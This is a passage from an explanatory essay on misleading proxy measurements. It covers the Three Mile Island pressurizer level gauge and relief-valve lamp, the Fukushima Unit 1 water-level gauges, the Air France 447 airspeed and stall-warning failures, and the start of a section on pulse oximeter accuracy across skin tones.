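About two minutes in, steam also began to raise the water level in the pressurizer. The pressure had fallen to about 11 megapascals, low enough for the hottest water in the circuit, under the dome of the reactor vessel, to boil. The steam collected in the dome and displaced water towards the pressurizer. Anderson compares the dome at this stage to a second pressurizer. After about five minutes, the water in the main pipes reached its boiling point too. By six minutes the gauge was off the top of its scale.

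The position of the leak made things worse. The open valve was on top of the pressurizer, and the steam escaping through it kept the pressure there slightly lower than in the rest of the circuit, which drew water towards the gauge. Anderson found that whenever the valve was open and there was liquid at the mouth of the connecting pipe, the pressurizer kept filling until it was full.

Two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps started automatically and began pouring about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the circuit. The operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, a condition they called "going solid", because without a cushion of steam in the pressurizer, the pressure is hard to control and equipment may be damaged. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, the operator Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the flow from the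 other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that he had thought too much water was being injected. Soon afterwards the operators began draining water through the let-down line, the circuit's normal outlet.

The operators were now steering by the proxy. According to the equation, a crew that holds *P* steady while *S* grows must remove one cubic metre of water for every cubic metre of steam that forms. The heating controller with its sensor in the sun cools the room in the same way.

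The damage could still have been avoided for more than an hour. The main pumps were driving a froth of water and steam through the core, and froth can cool fuel fairly well. But pumping steam made the pumps shake violently, and the operators, afraid of breaking them, turned off two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. The froth then separated, and the water settled at about the height of the top of the core. According to Anderson's timeline, the core began to emerge from the water about 25 minutes later. When the operators closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, the gauge still read about 790 centimetres, over two metres higher than before the accident.

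That water really was in the tank, but it could not easily drain back. The connecting pipe dipped and rose again, like the bend under a sink, and steam rushing up through it held the water in place. Computer calculations that Anderson cites suggest that if the tank had emptied into the reactor, the core would have stayed covered for up to an hour longer.

The relief valve was open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons (120 cubic metres) of water, more than a third of the circuit's capacity, escaped through it and the let-down line. Operators did not restore full emergency injection until almost an hour after the leak stopped, and by 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water. The President's Commission estimated that the cladding had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods and that parts of the upper core had exceeded 2,200 °C. The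 plant retained almost all of the radioactive iodine, and the Commission expected a negligible effect on people's physical health. It put the cost at more than a billion dollars. It also concluded that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had not interfered with the emergency pumps.

### A gauge that read correctly

After the accident, several investigators thought the gauge was broken because it had shown a full pressurizer beside a half-empty reactor. It compared the weight of the water in the pressurizer with that in a narrow reference pipe alongside, which was supposed to stay full. If the reference pipe had lost water, the gauge would have read too high.

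Anderson examined four possible faults. Hydrogen dissolved in the reference pipe's water might have bubbled out as the pressure fell, forcing out some of the water. But even an instantaneous fall would have caused an error of at most 145 centimetres, and the actual fall took half an hour. The water in the pipe might have boiled away, but the highest temperature recorded in the building was 81 °C, and water at the reactor's pressure boils at about 285 °C. A surge when the operators restarted a pump might have burst the pipes, but the pressure rose far too slowly for that. Heat might have damaged the transmitters, which turn the pressure difference into an electrical signal. In a test, transmitters of the same type spent 24 hours in steam at over 110 °C, and their error stayed below 5%.

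The gauge also had three separate transmitters, and twice during the day the operators printed the readings from all of them. Forty-three minutes into the accident, the transmitters showed pressure differences of 257, 269 and 279 centimetres of water. If the gauge was broken, all three must have gone wrong by nearly the same amount. Anderson concluded that the reading was correct to within about 4% of the gauge's range. Experiments that re-enacted the accident on a scale model of a reactor produced a very similar response.

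It is still unclear why several of the electric heaters in the pressurizer cut out between four and a half and ten hours into the accident. Some people took this as proof that the tank was dry. Anderson points out that most of the heaters failed while the operators were injecting large amounts of water, and that the connecting pipe was then about 150 °C below boiling point.

Having three transmitters protected the operators against a fault in one of them, but all three measured the level in the pressurizer, so even accurate readings could not reveal steam in the reactor vessel. The operators also had a pressure reading, which could have exposed the mistake. The pressure was falling while the level rose, and pumping too much water into a closed circuit should raise both. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, told the President's Commission that the two "have always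 performed consistently." When he arrived at 4:45, he had never seen the level so high with the pressure so low.

A further clue came at 4:11, when an alarm showed water collecting in the bottom of the reactor building. Nine minutes later, the neutron detectors showed a higher count than normal, because steam blocks fewer neutrons than water does. But more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, and nothing on the panel ranked them. The panel showed pressure and temperature separately, and no instrument combined them to show that the water was boiling.

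### A lamp that showed the command

The operators might have understood the leak much sooner if they had known that the relief valve was open. They also relied on a proxy for the valve's position, a lamp on the control panel that showed whether the electric power that opened the valve was on. When the power went off, they assumed the valve was closed.

The lamp showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. When the valve works, the two agree and the lamp is right. They differ only when the valve fails to respond, which is when an operator most needs to know its position. Years of correct readings would therefore have been no evidence about how the lamp would behave with a stuck valve. A switch tripped by the valve as it closes, or a flow sensor in the pipe behind it, would have been a better proxy.

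The plant did have a thermometer on that pipe. One emergency procedure gave 93 °C as the sign of an open valve, and another told operators to close the backup valve at 54 °C. But this valve or another one had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, found readings of about 92 °C in the logs from before the accident. That morning the temperature reached 141 °C. Zewe, who remembered the readings as around 110 °C, attributed them to heat left over from the valve's brief and proper opening. Because the plant had been running with a leak, the normal reading had risen to about 93 °C, so a reading at that level was no longer good evidence of an open valve.

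It is still unclear who worked out that the backup valve should be closed. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, asked about the valve on a conference call shortly after 6 a.m. Frederick once testified that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing it, and another time that the crew did so because they could think of nothing else to try.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

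A similar but smaller accident had happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve stuck open, and the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell. The operators interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because of the rising level. The reactor was at only 9% power, and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. The incident had no serious consequences.

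Several people recognised the danger. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memorandum that it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure, and the analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee. None of these bodies passed a warning on to the companies that ran the reactors.

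The President's Commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised safety issues and studied them to some depth but did not reach a decision on them. This happened partly because regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, which automatic equipment has to handle because operators have no time to act. A small leak gives operators plenty of time, so the outcome depends on what they believe is happening. An official study from 1974 had shown that small leaks were much more likely than large ones and could do the same damage, but the NRC made no systematic use of it. Operators could not have discovered the problem in training either, because the simulator could not reproduce it before the accident.

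Other inquiries blamed the accident on operator error. The Commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious one, but thought that poor training, confusing procedures and the failure to learn from earlier incidents had made such an accident "eventually inevitable". Davis-Besse supports that view, because the crew there had seen the same readings and drawn the same wrong conclusion.

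### Checking whether the level can be trusted

Eight days after the accident, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) required the owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors to tell their operators not to judge by the pressurizer level alone. Operators also had to stop overriding automatic safety systems. Once low pressure had started the emergency pumps, operators had to keep them running until either a second set of pumps had delivered a large, stable flow for 20 minutes, or the emergency pumps had run for 20 minutes and the water in all the main pipes was at least 28 °C (50 °F) below its boiling point. If that margin later disappeared, they had to start injecting water again.

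The margin, which engineers call subcooling, is the boiling temperature at the current pressure minus the actual temperature. At 11 megapascals water boils at about 319 °C, so water at 300 °C has a margin of 19 °C. If the pressure falls to 7 megapascals, the boiling point drops to 285 °C and the same water boils without any added heat.

This was a better measurement to act on because it addresses the condition on which the old inference depended. If the water everywhere is well below its boiling point, there can be no lasting steam outside the pressurizer, so *S* is zero and the level is again a fair guide to the amount of water. Hydrogen is an exception because it does not condense, and it filled the high points of the circuit hours into the accident at Three Mile Island.

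The NRC's task force soon required every pressurized water reactor to have a meter that calculates the margin. It judged in hindsight that the instruments at Three Mile Island had supplied enough information to recognize the loss of water, so it asked for better procedures first and new sensors second. By late 1980 the NRC wanted an unambiguous indication of poor core cooling that would give advance warning and cover every state from normal operation to a completely uncovered core. The indication had to work both when pumps were driving froth through the core and when still water was slowly boiling away.

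Besides the subcooling meter, plants added thermocouples (electrical thermometers) just above the fuel and a gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel itself. The thermocouples detect the very hot steam that rises from uncovered rods. The NRC asked for a main display that read up to about 980 °C and a backup that read up to 1,260 °C. At Three Mile Island, several instruments had gone off scale when they were most needed.

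*Instrument Accuracy in Reactor Vessel Inventory Tracking Systems*, a 1986 paper by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the NRC, describes the two main designs for tracking the water level. The Westinghouse design measures the pressure difference between the top and bottom of the vessel. With the pumps off, this gives the weight of the water, and so the level it would reach without bubbles. With the pumps on, operators can use it to estimate how much of the mixture is steam. The Combustion Engineering design places about eight heated thermocouples at different heights in a tube. Water carries heat away much better than steam does, so a sensor that suddenly warms up is probably above the water. Each sensor is accurate to within a few inches, but the gaps between them are 0.6 to 1.2 metres. Thirty operating plants had installed one design or the other, and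 21 of them had final NRC approval.

Each of the new instruments fails to detect some conditions. The subcooling meter gives early warning that steam may form but doesn't show how close the core is to losing its cooling. It can also miss steam, because the hottest water may be under the dome of the vessel, away from the temperature sensors. This happened at the Ginna plant after a steam generator tube ruptured.

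Thermocouples above the core may give the most reliable sign of uncovered fuel, but they depend on steam to carry heat to them. If the pumps stop when the circuit is already mostly steam, the remaining water may fall below the bottom of the core. With no water left among the rods to boil, no hot steam flows past the thermocouples, and the core can heat up without the thermocouples registering it. In some experiments, water falling back from the steam generators apparently cooled the thermocouples while the core below was still largely filled with steam.

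Vessel gauges work poorly in froth, where the water level is hard to define. Gauges with transmitters inside the reactor building can also give readings with large errors when an accident heats the building, and gas can get trapped in their connecting pipes. Plants that had built their own gauges reported uncertainties of 10% to 30%.

The NRC's guideline allowed an error of 6% in either direction, about three-quarters of a metre. Anderson and colleagues justify this limit by the warning time operators would have in an accident. In their example, the reactor has a hole of about 93 square centimetres, roughly 11 centimetres across, and the emergency pumps are out of action. Operators then have 15 to 20 minutes before the water drops below the top of the core and the thermocouples reach about 650 °C. An error of 6% shifts the apparent moment of uncovering by about five minutes. An error of 15%,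 about 1.8 metres or around half the height of the core, could leave no warning at all, because the core might be almost completely uncovered while the gauge showed it covered.

Some plant owners argued that a less accurate gauge would do. They said operators would ultimately rely on the thermocouples, so the level reading only had to move in the right direction, and procedures could allow for its error by telling operators to act at a higher reading. The NRC rejected this argument because operators who waited for the thermocouples might then overreact, flooding a hot vessel with cold water and severely stressing its steel. It also said that operators who acted at the higher reading might keep the water as high as the pipes that leave the vessel, and so lose more of it through a broken pipe. The reply seems convincing, because a safety margin against low water is harmless only if high water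 poses no danger. Even with an accurate gauge, in most cases the procedures did not tell operators to act on the vessel level alone.

### Fukushima: the reference pipe boils dry

In a boiling water reactor, steam for the turbine forms inside the reactor vessel, so the vessel always contains a water surface, and operators have always had a gauge for its level. Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was a boiling water reactor. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami followed a large earthquake, and at 15:37 the station lost power.

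The gauge worked much like the one on the pressurizer at Three Mile Island. Condensing steam normally kept a reference pipe full of water to a fixed height, and that water pressed on one side of a transmitter. A second pipe, connected near the bottom of the fuel, carried the pressure of the water in the vessel to the other side. The gauge converted the difference between the two pressures into a water level, on the assumption that the reference pressure never changed.

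The Japanese government's Investigation Committee, in *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, illustrates the weakness with an example. Suppose the vessel side presses with 60 kilopascals and the full reference pipe with 90. The difference is

60 − 90 = −30 kPa,

which on Unit 1's scale means a level 2.0 metres above the top of the fuel. Now suppose that about a metre of water boils out of the reference pipe, so that it presses with only 80 kilopascals. The difference becomes

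60 − 80 = −20 kPa,

and the gauge reads 3.0 metres, although the water in the vessel has not moved.

A pressure gauge that used the same reference pipe was barely affected. Even if the pipe had lost its whole column of water, the gauge would have read at most 90 kilopascals too low, when the reactor's pressure that evening was about 7,000 kilopascals. The level gauge's entire scale, eight metres of water, covered a range of less than 80 kilopascals.

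TEPCO, the plant's operator, compares the readings with computer calculations in *Estimation of accident progression based on the data measured for Unit-1*. By these calculations, the water fell to the top of the fuel at about 18:10 and to the bottom at about 19:40. At 21:19 the gauge read 0.2 metres above the top of the fuel. The fuel in Unit 1 was three metres long, so the reading was at least 3.2 metres too high. The gauge reading rose to almost 0.6 metres an hour later and to 1.3 metres by 00:30.

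No water was going into the reactor during those hours, so the level could not have risen for long. TEPCO concluded that the only possible explanation for the rising reading was a falling level in the reference pipe. Checking the reading against a record of how much water has gone in requires no knowledge of how the gauge works.

The reading began to fall at about 6 a.m. because water was now boiling out of the pipe on the vessel side too. By noon it had reached 1.7 metres below the top of the fuel, and it stayed there. Beyond the containment wall, both pipes were cool enough to keep their water. The Investigation Committee calculated that if they had boiled dry as far as the wall, the gauge would show a constant 1.85 metres below the top of the fuel, whatever was happening in the reactor. That is close to the recorded value, and the gauges at Unit 3 also stuck for hours near the Committee's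 calculated values.

Unit 1 had two of these gauges. At 2:30 in the morning their readings differed by about 0.8 metres, but by late afternoon both read 1.7 metres below the top of the fuel, even though neither was still measuring the water level in the vessel. The same heat had emptied both sets of pipes, a common-cause failure like that of the identical airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447.

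Anderson had considered whether water boiled in the reference pipe at Three Mile Island and ruled it out because the building was too cool. At Fukushima the containment became far hotter. The pressure in the vessel also fell, from about 7 megapascals in the evening to 0.9 before three in the morning, which lowered the boiling point of the water in the pipes. The Committee thought the transmitters were probably sound, since the same type had passed a 38-day test in steam at up to 100 °C. They measured the pressure difference correctly, but the scale converted it to a water level as if the reference pipes still held their water.

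When TEPCO later refilled the reference pipes of Units 1 and 2, it confirmed that their water had been far below the proper height. In a February 2012 data sheet, *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 1 Parameters of Water level*, TEPCO warned that some instruments might not be working properly and said it now judged the state of the plant from all of them together and from their trends. Because each false reading depended on how much water remained in the two pipes, TEPCO's engineers could also use the readings to work out when the containment had heated up. The fall that began at around 6 a.m. on 12 March is part of their evidence that molten fuel broke through the bottom of the vessel at about that time.

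## Air France 447: airspeed inferred from pressure

An airliner's speed display, like the level gauges at Fukushima, depends on the difference between two pressures. Early on 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably disrupted that measurement on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The false readings lasted about a minute. The engines and controls kept working, but within that minute the pilots put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. It fell into the Atlantic, and all 228 people on board died.

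Search teams recovered the flight recorders two years later from a depth of 3,900 metres. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, uses their data to reconstruct the flight almost second by second.

### From pressure to speed

Wings produce lift by moving through the air, so pilots need to know their airspeed, which is their speed relative to the air. Satellite navigation gives speed over the ground, which differs from airspeed because of wind.

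Aircraft therefore carry Pitot probes, tubes that point forwards into the airflow. Air that enters the tube comes to a stop, and its pressure rises. Other sensors, on the side of the fuselage, measure the pressure of the surrounding air. If *p*<sub>t</sub> is the pressure in the tube, *p*<sub>s</sub> the pressure of the surrounding air, *ρ* the air's density and *v* the speed, then at low speed

*p*<sub>t</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> = ½*ρv*², so *v* = √(2(*p*<sub>t</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub>)/*ρ*).

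Near sea level, air has a density of about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, so a speed of 100 metres per second produces a pressure difference of 6,000 pascals. If ice in the tube cuts the difference to a quarter of that, 1,500 pascals, the formula gives half the speed, 50 metres per second, because speed varies with the square root of the pressure difference. At cruising speed the air also compresses, so the aircraft's computers use a longer formula, but a blocked probe has much the same effect.

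Pressure is an especially good proxy because both it and lift depend on *ρv²*. Pilots fly by a speed calculated as if the air were as dense as at sea level. In the thin air at 35,000 feet, an A330 moving at 461 knots (about 850 km/h) displays 272 knots, which is a better guide to how much lift the wings can produce.

BEA gives an example of how an airspeed error affects other readings. An A330 is cruising at 35,000 feet into a 30-knot headwind when ice makes the displayed speed drop from 272 knots to 97. The displayed altitude falls by about 300 feet because the computers use the aircraft's speed to correct the outside pressure measurement. The calculated air temperature rises from −54 °C to −31 °C. The computers calculate the wind by comparing airspeed with ground speed, so they show the headwind as a 249-knot tailwind. No real wind changes that much in a few seconds, so the comparison with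 ground speed could expose the fault.

### Three probes and a vote

The A330 has three Pitot probes, each with its own heating control and its own computer for calculating speed. The flight-control computers normally use the median of the three speeds. If a blocked probe gives a reading of 97 knots while the other two give 270 and 272, the computers use 270. When one reading differs too much from the other two, the flight-control computers discard it and average those two. If those two then disagree, the computers discard both and leave more of the flying to the pilots.

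A 1996 crash shows the danger of steering by a single probe. A Birgenair Boeing 757 took off from the Dominican Republic with the probe on the captain's side blocked, probably by insects. As the aircraft climbed, the speed on the captain's display rose to 350 knots. In response, the autopilot raised the nose and the automatic throttle reduced thrust, which slowed an aircraft that was not going too fast. The co-pilot's speed display had been working at take-off.

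A vote relies on most of the readings being right. If ice blocks two probes and the readings are 272, 97 and 95 knots, the median is 97, and the correct reading of 272 looks wrong. BEA studied 13 earlier incidents on A330s and the closely related A340, and in two of them an autopilot was back in use while two false speeds agreed with each other.

Some invented figures show how much a shared cause matters. Suppose each probe fails independently on one flight in 10,000. The chance that at least two fail on the same flight is about

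3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 in 100 million.

Suppose that on one flight in a million the aircraft meets ice that blocks all three probes. That risk is more than 30 times as large as the risk from independent faults, and adding a fourth identical probe or making each probe less likely to break down would barely change it. Engineers therefore have to estimate common-cause failures separately when they calculate the reliability of duplicated equipment.

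Ice crystals can cause such a failure because they can enter a probe's tube, though they bounce off the outside and leave no visible ice there. The heater melts them and small holes drain the water, but if crystals arrive faster than the heater and drains can clear them, they build up and obstruct the airflow. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two, once there are fewer crystals in the air. Separate heating controls and computers did not protect flight 447, because all three probes flew through the same cloud.

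Having several instruments that do the same job is called redundancy. If they also work in different ways, which is called diversity, one cause is less likely to mislead them all. It can be hard to tell whether a check is independent. Later in 1996, an Aeroperu crew took off with tape over the sensors for outside pressure, which maintenance workers had forgotten to remove. The pilots distrusted their displays and relied on altitudes that an air traffic controller read to them. But the controller's figures came from the false altitude the aircraft was transmitting, and the aircraft flew into the sea.

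The A330's standby speed display used the same probe as one of its three main systems, so it did not provide an independent fourth measurement. The pilots could still infer speed without the probes, because at a given weight and altitude, a certain nose angle and engine thrust will keep an aircraft level at a known speed. Pilots following Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed therefore turn off the automatic systems and set the nose angle and thrust from a table.

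### From the first false reading to the stall

Shortly after two in the morning, the captain left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots took over. At 2:10:05 the speed readings from two probes fell, one for less than a second. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode without the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall. Within seconds, the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60.

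The flight-control computers had switched to alternate law because of a check designed to detect several blocked probes at once, but the crew received no message that the speeds were unreliable. The fault display listed only consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and changed so quickly that it added to the confusion. It gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which BEA thought could lead a crew to fear flying too fast.

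The pilot flying took the controls, made large movements to level the wings, and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. Startled pilots often make excessive movements. The pilot may also have been trying to regain altitude, since the displayed altitude had fallen by about 300 feet, mostly because of the false speed. If so, the pilot was responding largely to a measurement error, as a room heater does when it shuts off too early because its sensor is in the sun.

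The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The other pilot said "we've lost the speeds", read out fault messages, then noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds and showed 223 knots.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. About 15 seconds later all three speed displays showed 185 knots. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. When the captain returned at 2:11:42, the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still raised. It hit the sea at 2:14:28.

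The flight director, which displays green crossbars to guide pilots along a chosen flight path, may have encouraged the pilot to keep pulling back on the stick. The bars vanished when the measured airspeeds disagreed and returned automatically when two of them matched. When they came back just before the continuous stall warning, they indicated a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The procedure for unreliable airspeed requires crews to switch the flight director off, but neither pilot called for that procedure.

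### How the stall warning fell silent

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large. Lift increases with the angle up to that point and decreases beyond it. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The A330 has three sensors that measure the angle of attack, so its stall warning starts from a different kind of measurement than the Pitot probes provide. But the warning's logic also made it depend on airspeed in two ways.

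The stall warning sounds at an angle of attack that depends on the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. At Mach 0.8, the warning sounds when the angle is about 1.5 degrees larger than in normal cruise. At low speed the aircraft can safely fly at larger angles, so the threshold is higher. When ice made all three Mach readings too low, the threshold rose to about 10 degrees. According to the BEA, this probably cut the warning short during the pilot's first pull on the controls. The crew heard two fragments of less than a second each, when the warning should have sounded for several seconds.

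The second dependence had a stranger effect. If all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, the computers treated every angle reading as invalid and switched the warning off. In simplified form, the warning sounded only if

at least one measured speed ≥ 60 knots, and the largest valid angle > threshold.

The speed condition exists because the angle sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading. In slower air they could set off false warnings, for instance while an aircraft is standing on the ground. An airliner in normal flight never flies that slowly.

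During the stall, the air met the probes at a steep angle, and the measured speed fell far below the real one. The last recorded values were a ground speed of 107 knots and a descent rate of 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots. Together, ignoring wind, these give an airspeed of roughly 150 knots.

The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds because the measured speeds had fallen too low for the angle-of-attack readings to be treated as valid, although the angle was now above 40 degrees. About half a minute later the pilot flying pushed the nose down, which was the correct response. The angle decreased, the measured speeds rose, the angle readings became valid again and the warning restarted. Pulling the nose up lowered the speeds and stopped the warning. BEA found that the pilot apparently reacted to the returning warning at least twice by pulling up.

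When the stall warning was silent, either the wing was not stalled or the computers had rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. A separate message that the warning was unavailable would have distinguished the two cases. The designers could also have made the warning switch off only when the wheels were on the ground. The BEA suggested that keeping the warning active at all times might be better in some conditions.

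This flaw did not cause the stall, and by the time the warning stopped, the crew probably could no longer recover. The warning had sounded continuously for almost a minute before then, but the crew never mentioned it. They may not have noticed it, because people under a heavy workload can miss sounds and another alarm had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the stall warning. The pilot flying may also have heard the warning and disbelieved it, since the pilot later said they seemed to be going fast. The vibration of an approaching stall can feel like the effect of excessive speed.

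### The earlier incidents

Ice had interfered with A330 airspeed probes for years. In 2001, after speed readings had fluctuated or disappeared, the French regulator ordered airlines to replace the original Goodrich probes. Airlines could choose a newer Goodrich model or the Thales C16195AA, which flight 447 carried.

Both replacements had passed more icing tests than the rules required. The official standard covered water droplets that stay liquid below freezing, at altitudes up to 30,000 feet and temperatures down to −40 °C. Flight 447 was at 35,000 feet, above that altitude limit. Airbus had added tests with ice crystals in 1995, but had to assume a crystal size (one millimetre). No wind tunnel could reproduce every condition an aircraft might meet, and scientists did not know exactly what high clouds contain.

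In December 2008 Airbus told the European regulator, EASA, about 17 temporary probe blockages on its long-range aircraft since 2003. Nine had occurred that year, and Airbus could not explain the increase. Air Caraïbes had already decided, after two incidents, to fit a newer Thales probe to all its A330s. Air France, whose first incident was in May 2008, asked Airbus for a solution. Airbus replied that the newer probe, developed to cope with heavy rain, was unlikely to do much better with ice crystals.

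Tests by Thales then suggested that the replacement probe did perform better, and in April 2009 Air France decided to replace the probes on its whole long-range fleet. The first batch arrived on 26 May. Mechanics modified the first aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off with its original probes.

EASA had concluded in March that it did not need to make the change compulsory. Airbus classed a sudden loss of speed readings as no worse than "major", on the grounds that pilots were trained in the procedure for it. But BEA found no sign that the crews in the 13 incidents it studied had used that procedure. Four of the crews did not recognise that their speed readings were unreliable. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and in a wider set of 17 incidents many crews thought it did not fit their situation.

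The companies and regulators were reassured that every crew had kept control, but 17 safe outcomes are weak evidence of safety. Even if one such incident in ten ended in a crash, the chance of 17 without a crash would be 0.9<sup>17</sup>, or about 17%. The crews' reports were better evidence of the risk, because they showed that a safeguard the risk assessment relied on was not working as intended.

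### Better probes and a different source of speed

In August 2009 EASA ordered airlines to fit at least two Goodrich probes to any A330 or A340 that had been using Thales ones. US and European regulators later added ice crystals, and mixtures of crystals and liquid droplets, to the icing conditions in their certification standards. These changes make blockages less likely, but an aircraft's probes still all work by the same principle.

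A diverse measurement can use the angle of attack. In level flight the lift equals the weight, and BEA writes the relation as

*mg* = *K* *p*<sub>s</sub> *C*<sub>L</sub> *M*²,

where *mg* is the aircraft's weight, *K* a constant for the aircraft, *M* the Mach number and *C*<sub>L</sub> the lift coefficient, which depends mainly on the angle of attack. Solving for *M* gives

*M* = √(*mg* / (*K* *p*<sub>s</sub> *C*<sub>L</sub>)).

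A computer can estimate airspeed from the aircraft's weight, the outside pressure and the angle of attack, without a Pitot probe. Airbus offers a backup speed display based on the angle-of-attack sensors.

Those sensors can fail too. In 2008 an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed after its angle-of-attack sensors became blocked, which disabled the automatic protection while the crew was improvising a demonstration of it. The formula also becomes unreliable near a stall, where lift stops rising with the angle and two angles can give the same lift. The toluene tower had a similar problem, with two compositions giving the same temperature. This kind of backup is therefore most useful for preventing a stall.

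BEA also argued that training had not prepared crews for what happened. All three pilots had practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but they knew to expect the failure. The exercise also took place at low altitude, with all three speeds wrong by a similar amount, so it produced none of the fault messages that filled the display on flight 447. The two co-pilots had done their stall exercises at low altitude too, where the margin before the stall warning is larger. US and European regulators have since required airline pilots to practise recovering from stalls and other losses of control.

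### How much to blame the crew

Air France and Airbus have always denied criminal liability. A Paris court acquitted them in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash. The appeal court held a new trial and reviewed the evidence from scratch, according to Republic World's *Paris Appeals Court Finds Airbus, Air France Guilty of Corporate Manslaughter*. On 21 May 2026 it convicted both companies of manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Any further appeal would concern points of law, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026).

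The judges called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". They held that Airbus had underestimated the problems with the probes and failed to inform crews properly, and that Air France had failed to train its pilots. The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions. Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash* reports that both companies announced they would appeal.

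There is strong evidence that the crew's actions mattered. In a simulation without input from the pilot flying, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its nose angle and altitude changed little. One speed display was correct again before the continuous stall warning began, and all three agreed soon afterwards. The other pilot had noticed the climb and asked for a descent. In the 13 incidents that BEA studied, other crews handled similar failures safely.

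But BEA considered the pilots' surprise normal for any crew, and other pilots had also ignored the procedure and doubted the stall warning. In 2003 the pilots of an A330 operated by the Brazilian airline TAM lost their speed readings at 36,000 feet and also pulled up hard, raising the nose by 8 degrees. But when the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down firmly, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

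The TAM incident showed that pilots who made the same first mistake could still recover, which makes it hard to accept that the companies were solely responsible. But it also undermines the defence of pilot error, because it showed how a startled crew might react more than five years before the crash. The pilots of flight 447 had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning, while Airbus and the regulators had years of incident reports and could have changed the probes, the fault messages and the training for every crew.

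## Pulse oximeters: blood oxygen inferred from light

A pulse oximeter is a small clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that estimates arterial oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin (the protein that makes blood red) in the arteries that has oxygen attached. Ambulance crews, hospital staff and patients at home rely on it. The reference measurement requires drawing blood from an artery with a needle and analysing it with a laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter. Each sample gives the saturation only at the moment it is taken. A pulse oximeter needs no needle and updates every few seconds.

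Most people have readings of 95% to 100%, and people with readings below about 90% to 92% need medical attention, according to HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026). In people with dark skin, oximeters tend to read slightly too high. Researchers published evidence of this in 1990, yet the US guidance in force lets manufacturers test a new oximeter on as few as ten people, two of them with dark skin.

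### From two colours of light to a percentage

The oximeter shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger and measures how much of each comes out. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen, and somewhat less infrared, so comparing the two measurements helps estimate oxygen saturation.

Skin, bone and veins also absorb light, so the oximeter uses the pulse to isolate the arteries. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the arteries of the finger, and slightly less light gets through. *Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation Measured by Pulse Oximetry in Hypoxemia. Part 1* explains that nail polish absorbs light too, but its effect cancels out of the calculation because it does not vary with the heartbeat.

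For each colour, let *AC* be the size of the pulsing part of the signal and *DC* the steady level. The oximeter calculates the "ratio of ratios",

*R* = (*AC*<sub>red</sub> / *DC*<sub>red</sub>) / (*AC*<sub>infrared</sub> / *DC*<sub>infrared</sub>).

Suppose both steady signals are 1,000 units, and with each beat the red signal dips by 9 units and the infrared signal by 12.5. Then *R* is 0.9% divided by 1.25%, or 0.72.

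Physics alone does not give an accurate conversion from *R* to saturation, because tissue scatters the two colours differently. Manufacturers instead calibrate oximeters on healthy volunteers, who breathe air with less and less oxygen under medical supervision while researchers record *R* and take arterial blood samples. The manufacturer uses these pairs of measurements to make a table for every oximeter of that model. *Effect of Skin Pigmentation and Finger Choice on Accuracy of Oxygen Saturation* describes the usual volunteers as non-smokers with a normal body temperature. Manufacturers keep their tables secret, according to *Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones*. Researchers generally do not lower volunteers' saturation below about 70%, so lower readings fall outside the operating range.

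Textbooks often approximate the table by a straight line:

saturation ≈ 110 − 25*R*.

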